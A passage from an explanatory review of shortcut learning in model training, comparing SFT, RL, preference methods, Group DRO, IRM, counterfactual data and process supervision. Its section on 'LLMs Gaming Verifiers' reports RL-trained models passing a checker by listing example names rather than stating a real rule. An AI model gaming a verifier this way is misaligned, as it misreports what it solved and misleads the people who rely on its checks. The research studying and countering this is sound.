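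The methods produced different results on data that passed the audit. The next table gives results for the 7B model after training on OpenToM, a set of questions about short stories. First-order questions are about what a character thinks, and second-order questions are about what one character thinks about another's thoughts. A dash means the comparison did not include that method.

| Test | Untrained | SFT | RL without reasoning | RL with reasoning |
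|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, overall | 46.4% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 89.1% |
| First-order questions | 50.7% | 95.0% | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| Second-order questions | 45.7% | 77.3% | 79.0% | 87.7% |
| Questions about attitudes | 36.0% | 65.0% | 36.0% | 76.0% |
| ToMATO (conversations) | 67.5% | 56.8% | – | 70.4% |
| ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | – | 71.0% |
| OpenToM with the decisive fact changed | 46.0% | 66.0% | – | 81.2% |

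RL with reasoning beat SFT by 6 points overall, and the advantage came from second-order questions and questions about attitudes. On two multimodal datasets, which combine video and text, its lead averaged about 7 points. It also transferred better from OpenToM to ToMATO, where it scored above the untrained model while SFT scored below it.

The last row is the most informative about causal evidence. GPT-5 rewrote each story with a minimal change, such as "like" to "dislike", so that a different answer became correct. A model that relies on the decisive fact should change its answer too. If a model is right on a share $a$ of the originals and a share $c$ of the rewrites, it must be right on both versions of at least $a + c - 1$ of the pairs. Among originals that it got right, the share on which it also got the rewrite right is therefore at least

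$$\frac{a + c - 1}{a}.$$

The figure is 59% for SFT and 79% for RL with reasoning. Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the remaining RL errors to rewrites that left the right answer unclear.

However, the RL model in this comparison also wrote out its reasoning, while the SFT model did not. RL without reasoning did worse than SFT overall. The 7B model fell behind almost entirely on questions about attitudes, which have three possible answers and on which its score stayed at 36%. The 3B model did worse on most types of question and scored 60.1% overall, compared with 77.4% for SFT. RL alone was therefore not enough to beat SFT. Zhong and colleagues did not test SFT on worked solutions, because these cost more to collect than answers. That test would have shown whether reasoning is enough without RL.

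### Preference training

Preference training, a third family of methods, learns from better and worse responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs and makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single responses marked as good or bad. In the versions tested here, both methods learned from prepared responses rather than fresh samples from the model being trained, so their results are only indirect evidence about RLVR.

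Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama models of three sizes, then tested the models on wider data. The table shows average accuracy at 10% and then 90% for five of the nine patterns.

| Pattern in the good responses | SFT | DPO | KTO |
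|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: certain common words appear | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: every answer is from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: the answer includes a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: the answer never comes from the start of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
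| Documents: the response is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in mathematics and that SFT is stronger on questions about documents. That conclusion describes levels of accuracy, but resistance to a shortcut should be measured by how much accuracy changes from 10% to 90%. SFT lost no accuracy in mathematics over that range and lost a lot on documents, where its overall accuracy had been higher.

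SFT's larger losses may not be due to its objective either. It made three passes through the data, while the others made one, and its learning rate was four to seven times as high. DPO and KTO may have picked up less of the pattern because they changed the model less.

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested what a model's answer depends on. In one test, they kept the written reasoning fixed and added a misleading hint to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In another, they kept the instruction fixed and replaced the reasoning with random text. They measured each effect as a share of the largest possible loss of accuracy and averaged it over six math and logic tasks.

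| Mistral-7B | Effect of the instruction | Effect of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| After SFT | 39.4% | 32.4% |
| After DPO | 19.7% | 30.1% |

SFT slightly strengthened the effect of the instruction on the answer, while DPO made it much weaker. But most of the difference comes from one task, adding long numbers, where the effect was 100% for the base and SFT models and zero for the DPO model. Without that task, the average effect is 24.3% for the base model, 27.3% for SFT and 23.7% for DPO, so DPO is barely better than the base model. DPO also made the answer less dependent on the reasoning.

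Fu and colleagues report stronger results for RLVR. They added irrelevant numbers to mathematics problems and measured the relative loss of accuracy. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 2,000 steps of GRPO cut this loss from 39% to around 17%. When they trained another model with each method on the same dataset, SFT on worked solutions gave higher accuracy on the original problems, while RLVR gave higher accuracy on the altered ones. However, the irrelevant numbers had never predicted the right answer in training, so these results show resistance to distraction but don't show whether RLVR resists a cue that earns reward.

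### Why staying close to the base model can help or hurt

RL reinforces outputs that the model already produces, while SFT trains the model towards target outputs even if it previously gave them low probability. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that when both methods do about equally well on a new task, RL preserves more of the model's earlier abilities. The paper argues that RL on the model's own samples favours solutions with a small KL divergence from the base model. Lambert reports that across the paper's SFT and RL runs, this divergence, measured on the new task, correlated strongly with forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$).

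Huan and colleagues' measurements mostly agree. Their RL model's output probabilities moved much less than the SFT model's, and its internal representations also moved less on mathematics. But on the tests that need little reasoning, where SFT did the most damage, the two models' representations shifted by nearly the same amount (36.9 and 38.2 on the paper's scale).

Closeness to the base model helps if the base model already uses the evidence. That was the situation in the card game, where the model could read the rule before training. A stereotyped shortcut reverses it. Take again the model that uses the cue in 50% of its outputs, uses the evidence in 10% and fails in the rest. If both routes always earn the reward, the closest model that never fails uses the cue 83% of the time and the evidence 17%. Its KL divergence from the base model is

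$$\ln\frac{1}{0.6} \approx 0.51.$$

A model that uses only the evidence earns the same reward, but its divergence is $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$, about 4.5 times as large. The tendency that preserves useful abilities during RL therefore also preserves the preference for the cue.

Sampling doesn't solve this either, because a model that occasionally reasons from the evidence gets no more reward than it would by following the cue. That fits the results on ExploreToM and in the image-quality study, where GRPO strengthened reliance on source descriptions only when they predicted the rating. SFT had the same weakness in the video study.

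The comparison supports using RL with written reasoning when simple rules fail on the training questions, as they did on the audited theory-of-mind data. It gives no reason to rely on RL to remove a shortcut that works on nearly all the training questions. Shortcut-prone data can also mislead developers about which method to use. On ExploreToM, the 7B model scored highest after RL without reasoning and lowest after RL with reasoning, but the order of these two methods was reversed on OpenToM.

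## Whether more varied data or larger models remove the shortcut

Narrow data may explain most of these failures. Final answers separate the cue from the evidence when the two disagree, and a large model trained on many sources should see plenty of disagreements. Some of the experiments support this explanation. In the image-rating study, GRPO nearly eliminated the model's reliance on source descriptions when the researchers shuffled them, and the networks of Qiu and colleagues eventually learned to use the evidence when they had unlimited fresh examples.

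Larger models may also help. In case B, following the words helps only once a model reads them more reliably than the smile predicts the label, and a larger model is more likely to reach that point. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing models on human play and found that larger models and more data both improved causal reasoning.

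In the video study, by contrast, fine-tuning created a text shortcut in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the shortcut grew with the training set. The results may differ because extra hours of play bring new situations, while the extra video questions came from the same source as the first ones. Larger models also detect faint cues more easily, so increasing model size doesn't always make them rely more on the evidence.

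### What extra data changes

In case C, the smile agrees with the label on 90% of clips and the evidence on 80%. Ten times as many clips from the same source would leave both figures unchanged. Now suppose that a share $m$ of the training clips comes from a second source, where smiles are independent of the label and the evidence is as good as before. Across all the clips, the smile agrees with the label at a rate of

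$$0.9(1-m) + 0.5m = 0.9 - 0.4m.$$

The smile's accuracy across the combined data falls below 80% once the second source supplies more than a quarter of the clips. If the smile is right on only 10% of the second source's clips, that source needs to supply only a little more than an eighth. Past that point, the model follows the evidence when it conflicts with the smile, but the smile still affects the model's confidence unless it matches the label exactly half the time.

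The calculation assumes that the model can't tell the sources apart. If the first film crew always worked in one studio, the most accurate rule is to judge by the smile in that studio and by the words everywhere else. A large network can learn this rule, and it then keeps using the shortcut wherever it recognises the studio.

### What robustness requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent can adapt to a large enough set of shifts only if it has learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a score. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or adding noise. Hiding an observation from the agent also counts as a shift. The agent knows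 which shift has occurred.

The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the score. This covers classification but not tasks in which the agent's actions change what happens next.
- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.
- The agent decides optimally under every local intervention and every random mixture of them.

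For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's decisions then reveal the full causal graph of the variables that influence the score, along with their probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its decisions reveal an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under such shifts.

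The proof uses the points at which an agent changes its guess. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a person is friendly without seeing the clip, and knows that a director made a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of people act unfriendly. If a share $p$ of people would otherwise be friendly, the chance that the person is friendly is $(1-q)p$, and the best guess changes when this reaches one half. An agent that switches at $q = 0.375$ must have encoded $p = 0.8$. Many such switching points determine both the causal graph and the probabilities.

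The theorem applies to agents that are already robust and doesn't guarantee that varied training will produce them. Richens and Everitt say that the incentive to learn a causal model doesn't make a simple reward signal sufficient for learning one. If the training data fit several causal models, no agent can learn from them which is right. For instance, labelled examples from a single source generally can't show whether the label causes a feature or the feature causes the label. Unlabelled examples from a shifted source can in principle settle the question.

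The required robustness also covers interventions on every variable in the environment, which is far more than any developer's test set covers. Some shifts, including selection bias, don't fit the framework naturally. This matters for the smile example if smiling and friendliness were correlated because somebody chose clips in which friendly people smiled. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to tasks where actions change the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, makes this extension.

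### The argument against scaling

AI safety researchers have debated whether causal confusion limits what developers can achieve by training ever larger models on fixed data. The critics' argument starts from variables that the data leave out. Suppose smiling people are friendly in 90% of clips from family gatherings but only 50% of clips from shops, where staff have to smile, and tight framing hides both the setting and most of the other evidence. If three quarters of the smiling clips come from gatherings, a model that minimises its average loss learns that a smile means "friendly" with probability

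$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.8.$$

That figure is wrong in both settings. More clips from shops would bring it closer to 50%, but make it less accurate for gatherings. Critics conclude that more varied data can't replace labels that record where each example came from. They also worry about models that act on patterns learned from observation. For example, a model that has only seen smiles accompany friendliness might advise a rude salesman to smile, but this might not make his customers like him any better.

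Defenders of scaling reply that a large network can often infer the hidden setting from other clues, such as lighting or background noise. Critics accept that a network can guess hidden variables but doubt that it can confirm those guesses without labels or experiments. Defenders also argue that pretraining text explicitly explains many causes, including why shop staff smile, and that people too learn most of their science from books. Critics expect models to describe causes competently but question whether they will apply that knowledge reliably.

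Another argument for scaling is based on compression. A shallow pattern needs more exceptions as the data grows, so training should eventually discard it. A description-length calculation by Kasetty and colleagues supports this, except when the cue always predicts the correct answer.

The two sides also explain the same failures differently. When users asked DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, it mostly drew red signs. Critics saw this as a spurious correlation between stop signs and red. A defender attributed it to the training of CLIP, one of DALL-E 2's components. CLIP had rarely needed to distinguish captions that differ only in which object is red, and the defender predicted that training it on harder comparisons would fix the problem.

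Critics regard the effect of fine-tuning as the most uncertain point, because it might correct what pretraining got wrong or teach the model new correlations. In the image-rating study, the model learned a new correlation when the cue predicted the rating in the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning corrected the model when it did not. The model's size was the same in both cases.

### Counterfactual pairs

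Harder comparisons can come from counterfactual pairs, two versions of one example that differ in a single feature. If $x'$ is the edited version of $x$, a model $f$ can train on both with the loss

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\ell(f(x'), y'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the edited example. If an editor removes only the smile of a man who is mocking a colleague, the label $y'$ stays "unfriendly". If the editor replaces the mockery with sincere praise and leaves the smile, it becomes "friendly". The first edit penalises reliance on the smile, and the second rewards attention to the words. Such pairs can help even in case A, because editing creates the missing combinations.

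*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which automates the search for useful edits. An image generator alters a picture until a biased classifier changes its answer. A teacher, in practice a human expert, then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the generator has altered only a cue, and CFKD adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. In one test, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square but had learned to rely on the background. CFKD raised its accuracy, averaged equally over the four combinations of label and cue, from 51.1% to 94.5%.

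Hiding parts of a picture is easier but riskier. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*) find the regions whose removal pushes a classifier towards a wrong class, mask them, and train on the masked picture with the original label. They report gains of 5.70% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the same objects. The masking teaches a model to recognise a swan by its wings when its neck is hidden. But if the mask hides all the causal evidence, training with the unchanged label rewards the model for using whatever cues remain. The method tries to prevent this by checking that the masked picture keeps its meaning. Muting the mocking man's voice would destroy the clip's meaning, and a model trained on the silent clip could get the label right only from his appearance or surroundings.

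### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) keeps the data and changes the objective. It divides the examples into groups by label and cue, such as smiling friendly people and smiling unfriendly people, and minimises the loss of the group on which the model does worst:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \mid \text{group } g\big].$$

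In cases B and C, a model that follows the smile with 90% confidence has a loss of 2.30 on clips where the smile misleads, compared with 0.69 for guessing. In case C, a model that follows the words with 80% confidence has an average loss of 0.50 in every group. In both cases, the new objective is therefore lower for a model that follows the evidence than for one that follows the smile. In practice, the algorithm updates on all groups at once and gives more weight to those with high recent losses. Delzer and Bender found that it raised accuracy in the worst group from 1.8% to 50.3% on the bright squares.

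A large network can satisfy this objective by memorising the few exceptions. Its training loss is then low in every group, but it still follows the cue on new examples. Developers try to prevent this memorisation with strong weight decay and early stopping.

Reweighting has a similar weakness. With Makar and colleagues' weights, the tenth of clips that contradict the smile get half of the total weight in cases B and C, so 1,000 clips provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. Makar and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the model to represent clips with and without smiles similarly. They show that, under their assumptions, the penalty leaves fewer rules for the model to choose from but keeps the best rule that ignores the cue.

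### Looking for a rule that holds everywhere

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs data from several environments, meaning sets of examples with different sources or conditions. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input for which a single classifier $w$ is optimal in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e,$$

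where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. In Colored MNIST, colour is more reliable in one training environment than in the other, so the best confidence to place in it differs between them. Shape is equally reliable in both, so one classifier based on shape can be optimal in both. In the original experiment, IRM scored about 67% on the test with reversed colours, compared with about 17% for ordinary training.

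IRM depends on how the environments differ. If colour had been equally reliable in both, it would have counted as invariant too. Changes in the reliability of several cues can also offset each other. Suppose a smile is right on 80% of clips in the first environment and 90% in the second, cheerful music is right on 90% and then 80%, and their errors are unrelated. A model that counts how many of the two cues point to "friendly" can then be 97% confident when they agree and undecided when they conflict, in both environments. It scores 85% in each and satisfies IRM's condition, even though it uses only the two shortcuts.

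The exact condition is hard to compute, so the practical version penalises the model if rescaling its output would reduce the loss in some environment. A network that has memorised the training data already has almost no loss, so the penalty nearly vanishes whatever rule the network uses. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* found that the practical version can fail to find the invariant rule even on very simple problems, and can do worse than ordinary training in new environments.

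### How the remedies compare

Delzer and Bender compared several remedies on image classifiers. Most of their training sets had only 800 images, and in the "symmetric" ones the cue agreed with the label 98% of the time, which left eight images in each of the two small groups. "Asymmetric" sets had only one small group. Besides CFKD and Group DRO, the table includes deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group. The figures are accuracies averaged equally over the four groups.

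| Task and cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright squares; background (symmetric) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces; watermark (symmetric) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender (symmetric) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast (asymmetric) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size (natural data) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

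CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine comparisons but did not help on the asymmetric tissue images. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because Bender helped to develop the method and a classifier trained on balanced data stood in for a human expert as its teacher. In most of the tests, DFR had to reuse images that the classifier had already memorised, so the retraining had almost no errors to learn from. It did much better on the follicles, where each group contributed 93 images. The study did not test IRM. Delzer and Bender note that such remedies had mixed results in earlier benchmarks, where ordinary training was sometimes just as good.

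DFR and Group DRO also need group labels, and the figures above assume those labels are correct. Delzer and Bender tried to recover the labels with a tool that clusters images by the regions a classifier relied on. It worked well for the squares, but for the watermarks only 20% of the images it assigned to one small group belonged there. It produced no usable labels when gender was the cue. With recovered labels instead of correct ones, DFR's score on the follicles fell from 82.7% to 76.1% and Group DRO's from 79.2% to 73.5%. Choosing settings was also unreliable, because most validation sets contained only two images from each small group.

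### Variety that a model can recognise

Even a model that has the right ability may use it only on tasks that resemble its training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* builds language models that behave this way. The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on a mixture of two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are tagged "A" and refuses if they are tagged "B", while Bob does the opposite. Each reply begins with the character's name, so the researchers could see which behaviour the model was using. After fine-tuning, the model acted as each character about half the time.

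After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on questions with tag A only, the model answered as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on tag A, close to the original model's 65%, and fell from 40% to zero on tag B. The questions under the two tags were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on tag B had the opposite effect. The pattern also appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the tags.

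Covering more tasks did not remove the shortcut. In a version with six tags, the researchers built twenty behaviours into the model, each of which answered questions under three tags and refused questions under the other three. Training on three tags raised accuracy on those tags to about 60% and reduced it to zero on the other three.

Regular updates failed in a similar way. Another model contained three behaviours, each with a different cutoff year: 2024, 2025 or 2026. Under each behaviour, the model answered questions dated up to the cutoff and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 made the behaviour with the 2025 cutoff dominant, and further training on questions from 2026 made the one with the 2026 cutoff dominant. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

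These experiments show that reward on one set of tasks can select a behaviour that fails on another, even when both need the same ability. A model could likewise learn to read tone in the clips its developers vary but keep relying on smiles in clips that look different. The researchers planted the behaviours in these experiments themselves, so the results don't show how often ordinary pretraining produces anything similar.

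Suppose a developer has 10,000 clips from case B, including 1,000 in which the smile contradicts the label, and can add 1,000 more. New clips from the same source would add about 100 contradictions, as would clips from offices instead of kitchens if smiles and friendliness go together just as often there. Adding copies of 1,000 randomly chosen clips with the smile switched, but the words and tone unchanged, would add about 900. Removing the correlation completely would take 8,000 edited copies, all made from clips in which the smile agrees with the label. The copies would also have to look like the other clips, or the model could learn to ignore smiles only where it detects editing. More varied data helps when it breaks the link between smile and answer in clips that the model can't distinguish from those it will be given later, which new topics or more clips alone don't do.

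## Training signals that score the steps or test invariance

Edited clips can break the link between smile and answer only if somebody knows to edit the smile. Other proposals keep the training examples and change what earns the reward. A developer can score the model's reasoning along with its answer, or reward an answer only if it stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes.

### Scoring the steps

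Process supervision comes from work on mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues used word problems to compare feedback on the steps with feedback on the final answer. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues showed that a process reward model, which scores each step, significantly outperformed an outcome reward model, which scores only the final answer.

The earlier example of the woman with folded arms shows what step scores add to a GRPO update. Of the eight outputs, two reach the right answer from her words and tone, two reach it from her smile, and four reach a wrong answer from her folded arms. If a judge also awards a point for reasoning from her words and tone, the outputs receive the advantages shown in the table.

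| What earns reward | Words and tone | Smile | Folded arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for the right answer | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One point for the answer and one for the reasoning | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| One point, only if both are right | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The extra point favours reasoning from the evidence, but the update still strengthens the smile route until wrong answers become rare. The smile route's reward then falls below the group's average, which gives it a negative advantage. Requiring both to be right penalises the smile route from the start, but if the model rarely reasons from the evidence, every answer in a group would often get no reward, and the model would learn nothing from that group.

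### Three theorems about outcome rewards

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, offer a general explanation of why step scores should help. They divide an input into a causal feature $C$, a shortcut feature $S$ and noise, and write $R$ for the reward. Their central assumption is that the cue screens off the evidence on the training data:

$$R \perp C \mid S.$$

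In other words, once you know the cue, the evidence tells you nothing more about the reward. They also assume that the cue is much easier to learn, measuring difficulty by how many examples a randomly initialised model needs.

In the smile example, the screening assumption holds in case A but fails in cases B and C, where the words still add information once you know the smile. The theory therefore covers situations where final answers give little or no signal.

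The first theorem states that outcome training allows a representation $Z$ that depends only on the cue and still predicts the reward about as well as possible. For this representation,

$$I(Z; C \mid S) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that $Z$ reveals about the evidence to somebody who already knows the cue. This conclusion lies very close to the assumptions. Anything computed from the cue alone reveals nothing further once you know the cue, so the equation is true by definition. The more interesting claim is that training will find this representation instead of one based on the evidence, and the proof takes that from the assumption that the cue is easier to learn. In case A the equation doesn't even tell the two routes apart. The smile always shows which way the words point, so the quantity is also zero for a model that attends only to which way the words point.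 The work on simplicity bias and gradient starvation supports this part of the argument better than the theorem does.

The second theorem concerns the amount of data. Let $\eta$ be the share of problem types on which the cue still works, and $\delta$ the smallest average loss on the rest. The loss after a shift is then at least

$$(1 - \eta)\,\delta,$$

however many training examples there are. If smiles carry no information in 40% of later clips, for instance, a smile rule gets half of those wrong and has an overall error rate of at least 20%. But the proof takes for granted that the model predicts from the cue alone. More data can't rescue such a model, though it may lead training to a different one, as it did for the networks of Qiu and colleagues.

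According to the third theorem, if a cue can't produce intermediate steps that pass inspection, no model that is optimal under process supervision relies on that cue. A cue-based model has almost no loss when training scores only the answer, but it incurs a loss at every step when training scores the steps too. The result again depends heavily on its condition, which may not hold. A model could choose "friendly" because of the smile and then write a plausible sentence about the speaker's warm tone. The theorem is most useful to developers as a requirement that step checks reject any reasoning a model could write from the cue alone.

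### Altered rules of arithmetic

The accompanying experiment tests whether models follow a rule in the prompt that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. Chen and colleagues took 500 problems from the MATH test set and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each one under a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. They removed unsolvable problems, which left 472, and counted an answer as correct only if the model had followed the new rule.

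| Model | Supervision | Standard rules | Altered rules | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.01% | 38.14% | 29.87 |
| | Process | 69.92% | 58.69% | 11.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.24% | 43.64% | 35.60 |
| | Process | 81.06% | 73.35% | 7.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.44% | 22.03% | 24.41 |
| | Process | 47.80% | 36.78% | 11.02 |

Process supervision barely changed accuracy under the standard rules but raised it by 15 to 30 points under the altered rules. Models trained on outcomes often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated in the usual order. The base model had learned the standard order of operations before this training, so relying on it resembles a stereotyped shortcut.

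The researchers also examined the internal activations of two of the models. They built problems that changed the usual meanings of symbols, so that "+" might mean multiplication, and trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations. In the outcome-trained models, the classifiers could identify the symbol almost perfectly from the first layer, but could hardly identify the intended operation in any layer. In the process-trained models, they became much better at identifying the operation in layers 16 to 24. Each of these results comes from a single run.

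The differences in accuracy are large and consistent, but their cause is unclear. The paper doesn't specify the training data, or who or what scored the steps. If the process-trained models had practised following unusual rules, that alone would have raised their accuracy on this test. The paper also reports no results for the base models, so outcome training may have created the gap or merely left it in place.

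Chen and colleagues also note that the gap under outcome supervision was wider in the larger Qwen model, and suggest that larger models may get better at memorising shortcuts. But the larger model was more accurate under both sets of rules, and the relative drop was almost the same for both models. Accuracy under altered rules was 55% of accuracy under standard rules for the larger model and 56% for the smaller one.

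### Step scores for social reasoning

Steps in social reasoning are harder to score than steps in mathematics because whether they are right is often a matter of interpretation. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to score them. They wrote 800 theory-of-mind questions designed so that relying on simple cues would fail, and used 700 of them to train Qwen3 models with GRPO.

In one example, a small robot that lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human being stretches out its arms and spins, and the story compares it to a dancer. When asked what the robot is imitating, a model trained only on final answers favoured the dancer. The right answer is a glowing mushroom, because the robot could have seen one. The story's wording is the cue here, and the causal evidence is what the robot could have seen.

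The full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{fmt}}\,\big(w_o R_{\text{out}} + \tau\,(w_s R_{\text{struct}} + w_c R_{\text{content}})\big)\,R_{\text{len}}.$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ scores the answer, $R_{\text{fmt}}$ the format and $R_{\text{len}}$ the length and repetitiveness of the reasoning, and $\tau$ scales the two step scores:

- $R_{\text{struct}}$ comes from GPT-4o, which judges whether the reasoning goes through four stages in order: noticing social cues, interpreting them, working out people's goals and choosing a response.
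- $R_{\text{content}}$ comes from a reward model that judges whether each stage is accurate and rests on facts in the story. It learned from pairs of passages that OpenAI's o3 had ranked.

The next table compares versions of the reward. The averages cover eight tests of social reasoning, and the last two columns give the 8-billion-parameter model's results on two of them.

| Reward | Average, 4B model | Average, 8B model | New hard questions | Hi-ToM |
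|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.2% | 58.8% | 39.8% | 55.0% |
| Final answers only | 63.3% | 70.0% | 50.4% | 62.3% |
| Answers and step scores, without the length score | 67.5% | 70.1% | 52.6% | 62.7% |
| Full reward | 68.8% | 72.7% | 62.8% | 70.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced about half of the smaller model's improvement and about four fifths of the larger one's. Much of that gain probably came from the quality of the questions, from which many easy cues had been removed. This agrees with the results of Zhong and colleagues, whose models also gained most from data that had passed an audit for shortcuts.

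The contribution of the step scores is less clear. They added about four points to the smaller model's average but almost nothing to the larger model's until Wu and colleagues also scored length, so some of the benefit may come from shorter reasoning. Most of the larger model's remaining gain came from the new hard questions and Hi-ToM, and only 100 of the new questions were available for testing.

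The full reward did change the reasoning. When trained only on answers, the larger model often mentioned the answer options more than five times in the first quarter of its reasoning, which suggests that it was working backwards from them. When trained with the full reward, it hardly mentioned them until the end. In an audit of 80 questions, people judged its interpretation of the social cues correct 77.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% when training left out the content score, a difference of about five questions.

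Another test added irrelevant details to 40 questions, and the model trained only on answers lost the most accuracy. However, the researchers had picked questions that the fully trained model already answered correctly, which biased the comparison in its favor. None of these tests reversed a cue that had predicted the answer in training.

### A checker that renames the objects

A second family of proposals makes the final check harder to pass by luck or trickery, without scoring the reasoning. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model must find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". But a model can also answer "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound",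 which repeats the examples without giving a rule.

An ordinary checker applies the answer to the given trains and checks whether the resulting labels are correct, so it accepts both the red-car rule and the list of train names. The proposed checker first renames the objects, so that train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but keeps the colours the same. The red-car rule still sorts the trains correctly, but the list fails because no train is called train0 any more. Some models wrote the list as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or car10_1", which also fails because the cars have new names.

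Helff and colleagues gave models 250 puzzles at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows how many answers passed the ordinary check but failed after the renaming. The last column gives the share of the hardest puzzles each model solved with a real rule.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
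| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

Nearly all the shortcuts occurred on the two harder levels, where finding a real rule takes more work. GPT-5 nano accounted for almost three quarters of the shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it was allowed to reason more, although it also solved many more puzzles properly.

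None of the models without RLVR, including GPT-4o and the Ministral family, took this shortcut. That comparison is only suggestive, because Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo models with RLVR took no shortcuts either. The two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models are a closer comparison because OLMo-3.1 had the same training as OLMo-3 but with more RLVR. Of the two, only OLMo-3.1 listed examples.

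The strongest evidence comes from two training runs that differed only in the checker. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and lasted about 500 steps. In the run trained with the ordinary checker, the rewards under both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward under the ordinary check kept climbing while the reward under the renaming check levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run trained with the renaming checker, the two rewards stayed together throughout. Training with the ordinary checker therefore taught the model the shortcut, and switching to the renaming checker removed the incentive to learn it.

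This method works well because the model's answer is a rule, which a checker can apply to a renamed puzzle. The answer "friendly" is not a rule that can be reapplied, so a developer would have to run the model on a second version of the clip, with the smile switched and the words unchanged, and reward it only if both answers were right. A model that relies on the smile would fail on every such pair, while one that uses the evidence correctly would pass, even in case A. Making these pairs takes the same editing as making counterfactual training data.

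An invariance test also detects only shortcuts that depend on what it changes, so renaming exposes only answers that depend on names. If every eastbound train in a puzzle also happened to have a short car, the rule "eastbound if it has a short car" would pass both checks, even if the intended rule was about red cars.

### Causal critique without an answer key

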